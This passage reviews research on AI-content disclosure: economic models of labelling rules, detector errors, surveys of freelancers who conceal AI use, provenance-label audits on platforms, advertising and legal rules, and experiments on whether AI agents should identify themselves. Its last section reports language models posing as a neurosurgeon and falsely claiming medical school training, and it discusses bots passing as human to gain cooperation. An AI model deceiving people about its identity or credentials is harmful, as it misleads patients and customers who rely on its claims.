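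With these values, a platform that was free to choose would earn more by dropping mandatory disclosure and relying on its own detector once v passes about 1.3. The last two rows therefore describe a platform that must by law have a disclosure rule but can decide how strictly to enforce it. Wu and colleagues conclude more generally that a platform gains from mandatory disclosure only when AI's quality and its cost savings are both moderate.

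In this model, the rule always leaves creators as a group worse off. In the example with v = 1, their total profit is about 20 percent lower than when the platform only runs its detector, while the platform's revenue is about 15 percent higher. Without the rule, 40 percent of AI work goes unlabeled, and creators face no extra loss of trust for hiding it. The rule removes that advantage. It discourages AI work that viewers value less than human work, which raises the platform's revenue but reduces creators' savings from using AI.

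These totals leave out what viewers gain from knowing whether AI made a work. The model also measures overall quality by adding up v for every AI-made work, labelled or not, so a viewer who unknowingly watches AI work she would have avoided counts as fully satisfied. Wu and colleagues find that the rule can lower overall quality when AI work is better than human work (v above 1). That conclusion is weaker if people value a work partly because a person made it.

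### What viewers infer from a missing label

The model's most questionable assumption is that viewers value unlabelled AI work at its full v, however many creators are concealing. They do so even in the last row of the table, where all the unlabelled work comes from AI. Unravelling is the opposite extreme, in which buyers assume the worst about anyone who stays silent.

The penalty needed to deter concealment is smaller if viewers suspect that some unlabelled work is AI-made. Suppose they believe that a share s of it is, and value all unlabelled work accordingly. With v = 1, unlabelled work is then worth 1 − s(1 − f) instead of 1. If s is one half, the penalty needed falls from 0.49 to about 0.23 for the creator with f = 0.203, and from 0.14 to about 0.01 for the one with f = 0.602. If s is 1, unlabelled work is worth no more than disclosed AI work, so creators gain nothing by concealing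 AI use, as in the unravelling result.

Suspicion also hurts honest people. With s at one half and f at 0.203, Ann's hand-drawn picture would be worth only 0.60 to viewers who can't tell it from an AI user's. The model leaves out this effect because it fixes the value of human work at 1, so human creators in the model neither lose from other people's concealment nor gain from a rule against it.

The evidence suggests that viewers draw conclusions from a missing label that favour creators who conceal AI use. In *Cat-and-Mouse in the Gallery*, Du, Xue and colleagues (2026) studied an online art platform that began to detect AI images from their metadata and label them automatically. Unlabelled works then received more engagement and sales. An experiment described in *Unspectacular Feed* also found an implied authenticity effect for false claims illustrated with human-made images. If labelling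 elsewhere raised the value of an unlabelled work by 5 percent, the penalty needed for the creator with f = 0.203 would rise from 0.49 to about 0.52.

The model also treats the quality of AI work and the audience's reaction to disclosure as unrelated. *Beauty Is Human* proposes testing whether disclosure does the most damage to works that people liked and believed were made by humans. If it does, f would be lowest for the best AI work, and the creators whose work viewers enjoy most would have the strongest incentive to conceal AI involvement.

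### Errors in detection

Wu and colleagues assume that the detector is equally accurate for human and AI work, so an accuracy rate of 0.6 means that it wrongly flags 40 percent of human work. They also assume that every wrongly accused creator can appeal at no cost and win, so these errors have no consequences. If half of these appeals failed, one human creator in five would be treated as a concealer. With f = 0.203 and a penalty of 0.49, which deters dishonest creators, the average revenue of human creators would fall from 1 to about 0.73.

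Real detectors have two separate error rates. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) distinguishes the share of AI text that a detector passes as human from the share of human text that it wrongly flags. A platform can often reduce one by accepting more of the other, and a single β can't represent this important choice. An audit by Dutta, Jaimini and colleagues found considerable false positives in leading text detectors, which flagged liberal political writing more often than conservative writing. Some honest creators would therefore face a higher risk of being wrongly flagged than others.

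Detection rates also change as creators respond to them. On the art platform, evasion increased again once the platform introduced automatic detection, because creators adapted to its predictable rules. A penalty calculated for a detection rate of 0.6 would be much too small if evasion reduced the rate to 0.3.

### Other models of AI labelling

Wu, Hu and Chen (2025), in *AI and Human Creativity on Content Creation*, reach a more favourable conclusion about marking AI work. In their model, AI helps less skilled creators when the cost of human input is low, but it can drive highly skilled creators out of the market when that cost is high, which lowers quality. If the cost is moderate, watermarks on AI content help highly skilled creators stay, which raises quality and consumer satisfaction. Watermarks work better when few people remove them.

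The two models reach different results partly because human creators vary in quality in only one of them. If every human-made work has a value of 1, average quality rises when better AI displaces a human creator. But if some people are much better than others, concealed AI can drive out the creators whose work audiences would miss. A disclosure rule therefore seems more useful in a field with exceptional human talent than in one where most human work is routine.

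Cetemen and Ozdenoren (2026), in *AI and the Market for Signals*, study workers who submit AI output as their own to impress employers. Employers can't tell AI output from a worker's own, but they know that workers buy it and judge submissions accordingly. In the equilibrium the paper focuses on, where workers can buy AI output but not sell their own work on the side, employers still learn how able each worker is. Less able workers buy output, and the most able have to produce more to stay ahead of them, unless AI is very cheap. Concealment can therefore do harm even though it doesn't mislead employers about ability, because the most able work harder for the same recognition.

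Cetemen and Ozdenoren treat a watermark as a device that lets employers pay only for authentic work. Its effect depends on what the work is worth. A student's essay has no market value, so in equilibrium no student gains from access to AI and many lose. A perfect watermark would stop students from buying AI access and leave none of them worse off. But if the output is useful in itself and AI is cheap enough, workers are better off with AI, and a watermark that ended its use would remove that gain. They also warn that current tools cannot authenticate work perfectly.

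A platform could pay creators according to the value of their content, without needing to know who used AI. *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* (2026) models a platform that pays a fixed amount for any work above a chosen threshold of value. Under this scheme, no creator strictly prefers to work by hand, and the mix of content differs from what it would be without AI unless the AI reproduces the original mix perfectly. The scheme removes the reason to lie about AI use, but it doesn't give viewers the information that a label would.

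Certification by a trusted third party would help Ann prove her claim, but its value depends on what buyers expect. *Certification under Cheap Generation* (Bichler and Gopal, 2026) studies academic journals that must judge large numbers of easily produced papers. Once a journal has endorsed some worthless papers, its credibility depends on readers' shared expectations and can collapse suddenly, and the collapsed state is stable. A "human-made" certificate could fail in the same way if enough AI users obtained it, and Ann would then be paying for a certificate that no longer raised her price.

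## Observed concealment and whether voluntary provenance can last

The models show when a seller gains by concealing AI use, but not how many people do it. Researchers have to ask people or infer it from their work.

### What freelancers tell their clients

Hwang, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission*, interviewed 41 freelancers who find work through online platforms, surveyed 100 freelancers, and asked 145 clients matching questions. About 79 percent of the freelancers used AI. Of the 41 interviewed, 16 disclosed this only if the client asked, which was the most common practice. Five volunteered it, and three would not disclose it at all. The other 17 disclosed it in some situations, or reassured the client that AI had only helped.

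A freelancer who waits to be asked about AI use is concealing it only if the client would want to know. In the surveys, 25.9 percent of clients expected freelancers to volunteer this information, but only 8.6 percent of freelancers said they would. If freelancers and clients were paired at random, about 24 percent of pairs (0.259 × 0.914) would have a client who expects to be told and a freelancer who doesn't volunteer it. Actual concealment would be less common, because some of those freelancers don't use AI.

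Most of the freelancers said that bringing up AI felt unnecessary or awkward, like telling a boss which email program they use, so fear of a penalty explains less of this silence than one might expect. Nearly two thirds also believed that clients could usually spot AI use from the work itself. The clients were much less sure, rating their own ability to spot it at 3.11 on a five-point scale. Many freelancers may therefore be concealing AI use without thinking of it as concealment.

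Other freelancers had weighed the benefits of using AI against the risks. The one whose remark gave the paper its title thought the benefits were far greater, since few clients object strongly. Some freelancers may hide AI use that their clients would accept. About 66 percent of freelancers thought they were allowed to use AI, while 78 percent of clients said they would allow it, although the difference could be due to chance.

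Clear rules did not reliably lead freelancers to disclose AI use either. Hwang and colleagues showed clients' written policies to another 100 freelancers. When a policy banned AI, clients expected freelancers to disclose any violation, but freelancers often saw the ban as a reason to keep quiet, because disclosure would confirm that they had broken it. When a policy allowed AI for some tasks, most clients thought disclosure was unnecessary, while about half of the freelancers thought they had to volunteer it.

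All these figures depend on people admitting to researchers what they don't tell clients. The researchers also hired participants through the freelance platforms, as a client would, which may have made some of them more guarded. Nobody tested whether freelancers who promised to answer truthfully when asked actually did.

Survey researchers can make such admissions safer with a coin toss. Each person tosses a coin privately, answers "yes" after heads, and after tails says truthfully whether they have hidden AI use from a client. Because heads also leads to a "yes", no single "yes" reveals that someone hid AI use. If 65 of 100 people answer "yes", about 50 of those answers came from heads. The other 15 came from the roughly 50 people who tossed tails, so about 30 percent have hidden AI use. Hwang and colleagues asked directly, so their figures probably understate deliberate concealment.

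A smaller survey helps explain why people conceal AI use even in work they are proud of. Wei, Subbiah and colleagues (2026), in *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks*, found that people's willingness to disclose depended more on their communities' norms than on whether the work felt like their own. Several respondents feared that a plain label would erase their contribution and preferred to describe what the AI had done. Only 52 people finished the survey, many of them heavy AI users, and the researchers recruited them online and through their own networks, so the answers suggest motives but can't show how common concealment is.

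### Declared and estimated use in research papers

Researchers can estimate how often AI use in research papers is concealed without relying on anyone to admit concealing it. Many journals ask authors to declare AI use, so researchers can compare the share of papers that declare it with an estimate of the share that used it. One way to estimate actual use is to count words that chatbots use unusually often.

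Suppose, for example, that one such word appears in 2 percent of abstracts written without AI and 22 percent of those written with it. If it now appears in 8 percent of all abstracts, the estimated share written with AI is

(8 − 2) / (22 − 2) = 30 percent.

If only 1 percent of papers declare AI use, the other 29 percent appear to be concealing it.

That conclusion could be wrong in either direction. Scholars who read a lot of AI text may pick up its vocabulary. If the word now appears in 4 percent of abstracts written without AI, the estimate drops to (8 − 4) / (22 − 4), or 22 percent. But newer models may use the word less often, which would hide some AI use. If a journal doesn't require authors to declare help with grammar, those who used AI only for that aren't concealing anything, although the estimate would include them.

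A declaration can be true and still understate what the AI did. Among the ICLR submissions that Leysen and colleagues read, most statements reporting largely independent work by an AI still described it as help. A simple count of declarations would treat these statements as full disclosure.

### How creators respond to labelling rules

The art platform that Du and colleagues studied originally required artists to label AI work themselves, then began labelling AI images automatically. The switch allows a comparison of a duty to disclose with automatic enforcement. The researchers used regression discontinuity in time, which compares outcomes just before and just after a change.

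Evasion fell when the platform made disclosure compulsory, then rebounded when it began labelling works automatically. Du and colleagues argue that the disclosure rule deterred artists partly because they could not tell what the platform would catch. Under automatic labelling, unlabelled works also gained extra engagement and sales, which increased the reward for evading the label. Artists who had used no AI presumably shared in that gain.

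The method assumes that nothing else changed abruptly around the same dates. A new image generator released in the same month could bring in different artists and distort the comparison. Evasion is also hard to measure because the researchers have to identify unlabelled AI works, which the platform itself was struggling to do. Part of the rebound may have been unintentional. Once a platform labels images automatically, artists may stop adding labels because they expect the system to do it, and any file the system misses then looks like evasion. The result comes from one platform and a short conference paper, so it needs replicating.

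Disclosure rules can also change the work itself. In *The Indirect Disclosure Effect*, published in *Information Systems Research*, participants made pictures with an image generator. Most of those who expected their audience to learn that they had used AI withdrew from the creative process and left the picture to the AI. The researchers attribute this to a fear that the audience would not recognise their contribution. Audiences noticed the difference in the pictures, whether or not they saw a label.

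The creators' reaction makes sense if a label shows only whether AI was involved. Suppose an hour of revision costs an illustrator $10 of her time and adds $15 to the price when buyers credit her for it. If buyers who see an AI label assume she did almost nothing, the same hour may add only $3, so she stops revising. The buyers' low opinion of labelled work then becomes more accurate.

Some of the fall in funding on Kickstarter after its disclosure rule could therefore have come from creators who put less into projects they knew would carry an AI statement. A laboratory experiment that adds a label to a finished picture does not measure this part of the loss.

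A more detailed label might keep the illustrator working by letting her say what she had done. The cautious respondents in Wei and colleagues' survey wanted this kind of label. *The Indirect Disclosure Effect* supports the idea only indirectly, since it attributes the withdrawal to a fear of not getting credit.

### How provenance records get lost

If sellers can't be relied on to label their own work, the tools they use could do it for them. C2PA records are an attempt at this, but a buyer sees a label only if four steps succeed. The generator has to write the record, the file has to keep it through editing and uploading, and the platform has to read it and display a label. If each step worked 80 percent of the time, only 41 percent of AI images would carry a visible label.

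Provenance records often disappear without any intent to deceive, because ordinary handling such as compression can remove them. According to PPC Land, the IAB therefore recommends backing them up with an invisible watermark such as Google's SynthID, which is embedded in the image itself.

For *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, a reporter at the online publication Indicator tested AI labeling by making more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI and posting them on five platforms that had promised to label such content.

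| Platform | Share of AI posts labelled, March 2026 |
|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% |
| Pinterest | 67% |
| YouTube | about 50% |
| TikTok | about 33% |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105 images) |

Much of the failure came from incompatible formats. IPTC (2026) explains that OpenAI and Google put the statement about AI inside a C2PA record, but use different versions of the standard. Meta puts a similar statement in ordinary photo metadata. LinkedIn read the C2PA records but missed Meta's files. Pinterest read both formats but couldn't handle Google's more complex records. Each platform therefore missed files from one of the three toolmakers, which would account for a rate of about two thirds. Instagram appears to look only for the format that its owner, Meta, uses, even though Meta sits on C2PA's steering committee.

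The audit was an easy test because all the files came from large companies that say they mark their output, and the reporter wasn't trying to hide anything. Platforms would presumably detect deliberate concealment less often, and on some of them even the measured rates are too low to deter it. In the model by Wu, Zhang and Mehra, deterring a creator who would lose 39.8 percent by disclosing takes a penalty of 2.3 times the work's earnings at Instagram's rate, compared with 0.08 times at LinkedIn's.

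People disagree about what the audit implies for voluntary schemes. David Evan Harris, who helped write California's AI Transparency Act, told Indicator that the companies' voluntary commitments "cannot be taken seriously". But every platform except Instagram had improved since Indicator's first audit in October 2025, a larger test with 516 posts. Mismatched formats are also much easier to fix than a lack of interest in labelling. Brendan Quinn, IPTC's managing director, thinks the platforms have the talent to implement C2PA quickly and lack only the will.

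Platforms have a reason not to label AI content. They earn money when people click, so a label that reduces clicks hurts them as well as the advertiser. YouTube has tried to reduce the penalty for creators. The Next Web's *YouTube will now automatically label AI-generated videos* (2026) reports that labelled videos will keep their place in recommendations and their eligibility to earn money. But YouTube can't promise that viewers won't avoid them.

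If a provenance record leads to a visible label and the label reduces sales, some customers will prefer a generator that leaves no record, which gives toolmakers a reason not to add one. Large companies have nevertheless kept adding records. Mantzarlis (2025), in *The Indicator Guide to AI labels*, describes this as part of a "grand bargain" with regulators, in which companies may build general-purpose AI tools if they also invest in transparency. Small toolmakers that regulators rarely notice have less reason to make that investment.

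### Labels limited to material uses

The advertising industry has responded by asking for fewer labels. The voluntary framework from the IAB (2026) calls for a label only where AI use could mislead people. The IAB published the first version in January 2026 and the second on 18 August. PPC Land describes the second version in detail.

One of the framework's examples suggests that the furniture maker has to label her picture, even though it looks just like the real chair and so might seem exempt under the general test. In that example, a retailer that generates furniture images from prompts, without photographing the product or the room, has to label them. But a supplement company that puts a real photograph of its product in front of an AI-generated kitchen doesn't, so the furniture maker could avoid the label by photographing the chair and generating only the room. Text such as slogans and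 product descriptions generally needs no label.

A labelled advertisement carries either the words "AI-generated" or a small sparkle icon. The IAB is also defining two entries for the C2PA record, one for whether the AI use met the threshold and one for whether the advertiser applied a label. Software can fill in details such as the time and the tool's version, but a person at the company decides whether the use was material.

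The IAB considers the 31.5 percent fall in clicks justified only when an advertisement could mislead people. Caroline Giegerich, who led the work, adds that labelling everything "teaches consumers to ignore labels".

Whether the click argument works depends on why people stop clicking. If they care about AI involvement in itself, as readers of fiction seem to, leaving off the label withholds information that matters to their choice. If they take "AI-generated" to mean that the product looks different in reality, a label on an accurate picture misleads them. The German Instagram experiment gives some support to the second explanation, because "AI-generated" lowered belief in a post about as much as "Misleading" did. But most of the pictures in that experiment were deceptive, and click data alone can't distinguish between the two explanations.

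The survey evidence in the framework contradicts the click data less than it seems to, though it looks more favourable to labels. Among Gen Z and Millennial consumers, 73 percent said that knowing an advertisement was made with AI would increase their likelihood of buying or have no effect. If the other 27 percent all stopped clicking and nobody else changed their behaviour, clicks would fall by 27 percent, not far from the measured fall.

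Narrow labels make viewers think worse of each labelled advertisement, a drawback missing from the IAB's argument. Suppose viewers would value an advertisement with no AI at 100, a harmless AI advertisement at 90 and a misleading one at 40. If four in five AI advertisements are harmless and all of them carry the same label, a viewer who can't tell them apart would value a labelled advertisement at 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 40 = 80. If only the misleading ones carry the label, that value drops to 40. An advertiser with a borderline case would then lose 60 by labelling it instead of 20, and she decides whether it is borderline.

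However, a narrow rule requires much less of most sellers, and people are more likely to follow a rule that rarely hurts them. Steam similarly narrowed its disclosure rule in January 2026 to AI content that players encounter, such as art and sound, leaving out tools that only make development more efficient. A programmer who uses a coding assistant no longer has to wonder whether to mention it. A studio that uses AI-made art, which is probably what most players object to, still faces the full penalty for disclosing it. Narrowing a rule therefore leaves fewer sellers tempted to break it, but those sellers are as tempted as before.

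Under EU law, an advertiser can't rely on every exemption in the IAB framework. PPC Land notes that the IAB does not require a label for an authorised clone of a celebrity's voice in an ordinary endorsement, but Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has no such exception.

### Compulsory marking and its sanctions

Legislators have moved part of the duty to disclose AI involvement from sellers to toolmakers and platforms. The main current rules differ a lot in whom they bind and how much they can cost.

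| Rule | Who has to act | Main duty | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Providers and deployers | Mark generated content; disclose deepfakes and some AI text | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| California AI Transparency Act (SB 942) | Makers of generators, with large platforms to follow in 2027 | Embed hidden records in AI images, video and audio | $5,000 per violation for each day, as the Act stood in August 2026 |
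| California SB 1050 | Advertisers | Disclose AI-generated performers in video and audio advertisements | Includes a ban on further use of the advertisement |
| New York synthetic performer law | Advertisers | Disclose AI-generated performers, except in audio-only advertisements | $1,000, then $5,000 for each later violation |

The European marking duty in Article 50 began to apply on 2 August 2026, with a deadline of 2 December for systems already on the market. About 190 companies and organisations had signed the accompanying voluntary code of practice by the end of July. Google signed nine days before the duty took effect, and Meta followed within days. The timing suggests that the signatures had more to do with the approaching law than with enthusiasm for labels.

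California's Act began to apply on 2 August. According to *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026), an alert from the law firm Morgan Lewis, it covers generators with more than one million monthly users. It requires them to put a hidden record in every AI image, video and audio file, give users the option of a visible label, and provide a free tool for checking files. It does not cover text, including novels and freelance articles.

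Less than two months later, the state rewrote the law. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) reports that SB 1000, which took effect on 30 September, removed the one-million-user threshold. The duty to embed a hidden record now applies to any generator that is publicly accessible in California. This matters for whether marking can last, because customers can no longer avoid labels by switching to a smaller company that the law doesn't cover. Some gaps remain. Companies have no duty to check what licensees do, though a company that learns a licensee has altered its system so that it no longer complies has 72 hours to act.

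SB 1000 also dropped the requirement to offer a visible label. What buyers see will therefore depend on platforms, which must detect the hidden records and show them to users from 1 January 2027. Another new law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 2713*, bars large platforms from knowingly stripping provenance data from content from the same date, as far as technically feasible. It protects only records that follow a widely adopted standard. The Governor of California's *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) also lists a ban on deleting digital watermarks among the measures he signed on 30 September.

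The chairs of the group that drafted the European marking rules describe them as aligned with California's, according to *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026), from Senator Josh Becker's office. A toolmaker that has to mark files for both markets has little reason to build a separate unmarked version for other markets.

Rules for advertisers are narrower. SB 1050 requires explicit disclosure when a video or audio advertisement uses AI-generated performers to sell something (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom signs new law to protect workers*, 2026). It applies only if the performer features prominently and is not recognisable as a real person (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*, 2026). The advertising industry opposed the bill, arguing that it "places severe burdens on ordinary commercial speech" (MediaPost,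 *Gov. Newsom Signs Law Requiring Disclosure Of AI-Generated Performers In Ads*, 2026). Yet 72 percent of advertisers in a survey cited by the IAB wanted industry standards for disclosure, while only 17 percent thought every use of AI needed disclosing. Advertisers may favour a standard that also binds their rivals, provided the industry writes it.

### Whether the fines are large enough

Fines deter concealment only if they are large compared with the profit lost by labeling. Suppose the furniture maker's advertisement shows an AI-generated person in the chair and would bring her $2,000 in profit without a label. If a label would cut that profit by 30 percent, she would lose $600 by disclosing. New York's fine for a first violation is $1,000, so she does better by concealing unless the chance of being fined is above 60 percent. For a later violation, the fine is $5,000 and the threshold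 falls to 12 percent.

The same fines would do little to deter a national brand. If its campaign would earn $2 million unlabeled and labeling would reduce that by $600,000, even a guaranteed $5,000 fine would not change the decision. The total fine could be much larger if authorities counted many violations in one campaign, and a large brand may worry more about bad publicity than about the fine. The European maximum rises with turnover, so a firm with a turnover of €1 billion could be fined up to €30 million, though regulators may impose far less.

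Fines and hidden records work better together than separately. An investigator who finds a suspicious advertisement can check the original file for a record, which makes a fine more likely without anyone having to judge by eye whether a picture came from AI. A record is much less useful if nobody has a duty to display it or act on it, and enforcing a fine without a record depends on AI detectors, which wrongly flag some human-made work as AI.

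### Certificates of human work

Human makers could also solve the problem by proving that they used no AI. Whether Ann, the illustrator from the earlier example, would profit from a certificate depends on what buyers assume about pictures without one.

Suppose a certificate costs $10 per picture, and buyers pay $100 for a picture they know to be human-made and $40 for one they know to be AI-made. If they believe a tenth of uncertified pictures are AI-made, they pay 0.9 × $100 + 0.1 × $40 = $94 for one. A certificate would raise a human artist's price by only $6, so she doesn't buy it. If they believe three in ten are AI-made, the uncertified price is $82, and the certificate is worth $18 to her. In general, if buyers believe a share s of uncertified pictures is AI-made, the uncertified price is $60 × s below $100, so certificates sell once s is above one in six.

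Certificates therefore do little to support disclosure in markets where people still trust unlabelled work. AI labels can even weaken demand for certificates, because buyers may take a missing label as a good sign, as they seem to have done on the art platform.

That could change quickly. As certified pictures leave the uncertified group, AI pictures make up a larger share of what remains, so the uncertified price falls and the next human maker has more reason to buy a certificate. The main obstacle is then fraud by AI users such as Carl. Camera records may be harder to fake than a written promise. From 2028, California will require makers of cameras and recorders sold there to let users include provenance information. Photographers can use such records as evidence that a picture began in a camera, but illustrators and novelists have no equivalent device.

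### Why voluntary schemes may collapse

Voluntary labeling could collapse because the people who would make a label respectable have the strongest reason to drop it. For example, three sellers might each use AI to a different degree. An unlabeled picture sells for $95, but concealing AI use also brings risk and worry, which are greater for heavy users because exposure would hurt them more.

| Seller's AI use | Price if buyers know the details | Return from concealing, after risk |
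|---|---|---|
| Light | $90 | $85 |
| Moderate | $70 | $65 |
| Heavy | $50 | $55 |

If everyone uses the same simple AI label, buyers can't tell the three sellers apart and pay the average, $70. The light user does better by concealing, so he drops the label. The average price of a labelled picture then falls to $60, and the moderate user drops it too. That leaves only the heavy user, whose labelled pictures sell for $50, so she also conceals. Nobody uses the label any more, even though two of the three sellers would have preferred to disclose if buyers had known exactly how much AI each had used.

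With a detailed label, the light user gets $90 for disclosing and the moderate user $70, both more than they would get by concealing, so only the heavy user stops disclosing. This fits the evidence from Kickstarter, where detailed disclosures were associated with smaller losses. The example assumes that buyers go on paying $95 for unlabelled pictures. If they became suspicious as labels disappeared, that price would drop and the collapse in disclosure might stop halfway.

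Five large platform companies promised to label AI content, but in the second audit none labelled more than about two thirds of it. Platforms that earn less from labelled work have little reason to keep such a promise when there is no penalty for breaking it.

### Where they could survive

Voluntary disclosure is more likely to last where the label carries little penalty, because people have little reason to abandon it. The Microsoft engineers did not detectably penalize AI-assisted code, so a programmer there loses almost nothing by disclosing it. A campaign group that labels an AI-written policy argument probably loses little persuasiveness.

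Voluntary disclosure can also survive where buyers and sellers deal with each other repeatedly and the buyer can insist on knowing. If a client asks about AI before signing a contract, a freelancer would have to lie to conceal its use, and most freelancers who wait to be asked say they would answer. Hwang and colleagues report that freelancers who had already worked under explicit AI policies were better at understanding new ones. This arrangement is much harder to copy in a market of strangers, such as a feed of advertisements, where buyers have no chance to ask.

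Some provenance records benefit the person who attaches them. A news photographer gains from proof that a camera took her picture, so she has a reason to stay in a voluntary scheme even without a penalty for leaving. Provenance records could therefore become common on photographs but stay rare on AI images, unless the law requires generators to add them. Viewers would then learn most from the record on a real photograph, and they would gradually come to suspect images without one.

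Hidden records have stayed on AI images so far partly because few buyers see them, and sellers lose nothing from a record that nobody reads. Indicator reports that companies have attached billions of machine-readable signals, while platforms often failed to turn them into labels. Once large platforms have to show provenance to users in California, more of those records will become visible disclosures, and sellers who never objected to the metadata may start looking for ways to avoid it.

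## Whether AI agents should say what they are

A buyer can look at a picture first and check its provenance record later, but someone on the phone with an AI agent has to decide during the call how far to trust it. In 2018 Google presented Duplex, a telephone assistant that booked restaurant tables in a voice that said "um" and could pass for human. Critics called it deceitful, and some demanded that such machines identify themselves before any conversation. That demand is harder to judge because an experiment published the following year found that people got worse results from a machine once they knew what it was.

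### The cooperation game

Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues had 698 people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma (*Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*, 2019). In each round, two players separately choose to cooperate or defect. With typical payoffs, each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Defecting earns more points in any single round, whatever the other player does. But over 50 rounds, two players who always cooperate get 150 points each, while two who always defect get 50 each.

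Participants played at least 50 rounds with either another person or a bot that used a learning algorithm called S++. The researchers told about half of them the truth about their partner and told the rest the opposite. The resulting four groups, of 160 to 188 people each, match the four cells of the table used for the armchair advertisement.

Averaged over partners labeled as bots and as humans, participants cooperated in 46 percent of rounds with actual bots and 41 percent with actual people. The bot rewarded cooperation and forgave occasional lapses, which kept cooperation steady, while cooperation between people declined. But labeling a partner as a bot lowered cooperation by about ten percentage points, twice the bot's advantage. A bot that passed as human therefore received more cooperation than a real person, while an identified bot received less, at least until late in the game, when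 cooperation between people had fallen to the same level.

Whether the partner was labelled a bot or a human made no reliable difference to people's first move. By the second round, the odds that they would cooperate were about 1.6 times as high with a partner labelled human as with one labelled a bot, after adjusting for what the partner had just done. So people may not have expected much worse of a bot at the start, but they responded less generously when it behaved the same way as a human.

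They probably lost money by it, since those who cooperated more with bots tended to earn more. The researchers told another 190 people that they would do better to treat the bot as if it were human, but this made no difference.

Part of the ten-point loss may come from how the bot, S++, responds to defection. When people defect, S++ lowers its expectations and then does less to reach mutual cooperation. Its expectations fell further when people knew it was a bot. A disclosure penalty can grow this way over a long relationship, and an experiment that collects a single rating would miss that growth.

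### Language models as partners

The bot in that experiment could not talk, and the games took place in the winter of 2017–18. *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025) found a similar penalty with ChatGPT. In the main experiment, 2,905 people played five economic games in which ChatGPT sometimes decided on behalf of another participant, who kept the earnings. In the prisoner's dilemma, people cooperated 56 percent of the time when a person decided and 49 percent when ChatGPT did. In a game that required trusting the partner with money, the figures were 74 and 62 percent. Experience with ChatGPT did not significantly reduce the resulting loss of earnings.

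Many participants made two choices side by side, one in case a person was deciding and one in case ChatGPT was. This may have exaggerated the difference by drawing attention to it.

Another group did not know whether their partner had handed the decision to ChatGPT. They did not treat the partner measurably worse than people who knew that a human was deciding, even though they expected delegation to be common. People seem to penalize a partner only when they know that a machine is deciding for that particular partner.

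Conversation may make the penalty less important. In Anwar and Georgalos (2026), *Playing Against the Machine*, 234 people played repeated prisoner's dilemmas, most of them against OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which they knew was an AI. Those playing the AI cooperated in 49 percent of rounds without chat, 84 percent with one exchange of messages before each game, and 85 percent with chat before every round. People who chatted with another person before every round cooperated about 8 percentage points less than those who chatted with the AI, but that gap was borderline overall and unreliable in the last three of the seven games.

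This does not show that conversation removes the disclosure penalty. The experiment compared a known AI with a known human, and the two behaved differently. GPT-5.2 began at least nine games in ten by cooperating and rarely defected first, which may have outweighed a remaining penalty. To test this, researchers would have to repeat the chats with GPT-5.2 introduced as a person. The experiment also had no group that played another person without chat, so it is unclear whether there was a penalty even without conversation.

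*When Trust Collides* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduced the same model, GPT-4 Turbo, to 30 people as a human, a rule-based program and a language model, and the label changed most measures of cooperation. But *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut, 2026) studied groups whose members saw only anonymous, combined results, and found that the group's behaviour predicted cooperation while the labels did not. Labels may matter less when nobody can tell which member did what.

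One possible reason for the penalty is that people feel less obliged to a machine. Choi and colleagues suggested this about borrowers who broke their promises to an automated caller. In their review *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026) suggest that people may expect an artificial partner to cooperate while feeling less obliged to cooperate in return. Anwar and Georgalos cite earlier experiments in which people expected an AI to be as cooperative as a human, but cooperated with it less and felt less guilt about exploiting it.

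### Trust in a copy of one's own voice

In *Dynamic Voice Clones Elicit Consumer Trust*, Schanke, Burtch and Ray found no disclosure penalty in a trust game with 1,118 people in the United States and Canada. Each participant could keep a small sum or risk it by trusting a partner, who could then take the money or roll a die that gave both players a good chance of a payoff. The partner was always an AI and always rolled the die.

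Participants had first read a consent statement over the phone. For some, software used the recording to copy their voice and delivered the partner's message in it, usually a promise to roll the die. Others heard a standard computer voice, read a text message or received no message.

About 75 percent of participants trusted the partner whether or not the researchers had disclosed that it was an AI. With 458 people in the disclosed groups and 660 in the undisclosed groups, the margin of error is about five percentage points either way, so a small penalty remains possible. Trust was highest, at 89.5 percent, among people who knew they were dealing with an AI and heard a copy of their own voice. But the copies sounded rough, and Schanke and colleagues note that many people in the undisclosed groups may have guessed that they were dealing with a machine, in which case disclosure added little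 information.

The published version of the research, *Digital Lyrebirds*, also found no evidence that disclosure weakens the effect of a cloned voice. This suggests that a company can be honest about using a bot and still benefit from the technique, but disclosure did not protect people from a bot that wins their trust by imitating their own voice. Eyal Zamir, who reviewed the research for the law site Jotwell, points out that participants learned that their partner was a bot, but not that it was imitating their voice. He argues that people have a right to significant information of this kind even if it would not change what they do.

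### The case for self-identification

Neither Zamir's argument nor the argument from consent depends on consequences. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues hold that a machine may hide what it is only if the people who deal with it consent, because hiding it without their consent violates their autonomy and dignity. This consent is difficult to arrange, because a machine cannot ask someone for permission to pass as human without revealing that it is a machine. People could only agree in advance to a general policy.

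Concealment can also let a company profit from a false belief that it could correct in one sentence. For example, a borrower may accept a loan partly because she thinks a person is advising her. The large fall in loan sales after disclosure gives lenders a strong incentive to conceal AI, but it is also evidence of how much that belief mattered to customers.

Accountability is another reason for disclosure. People who think a human has given them advice will assume that someone with training and experience can answer for it. That assumption can be badly wrong. In Diep (2025), *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas*, some language models playing a neurosurgeon said their knowledge came from medical school and surgical residencies. A patient who knew she was talking to an AI would at least have reason to doubt that claim.

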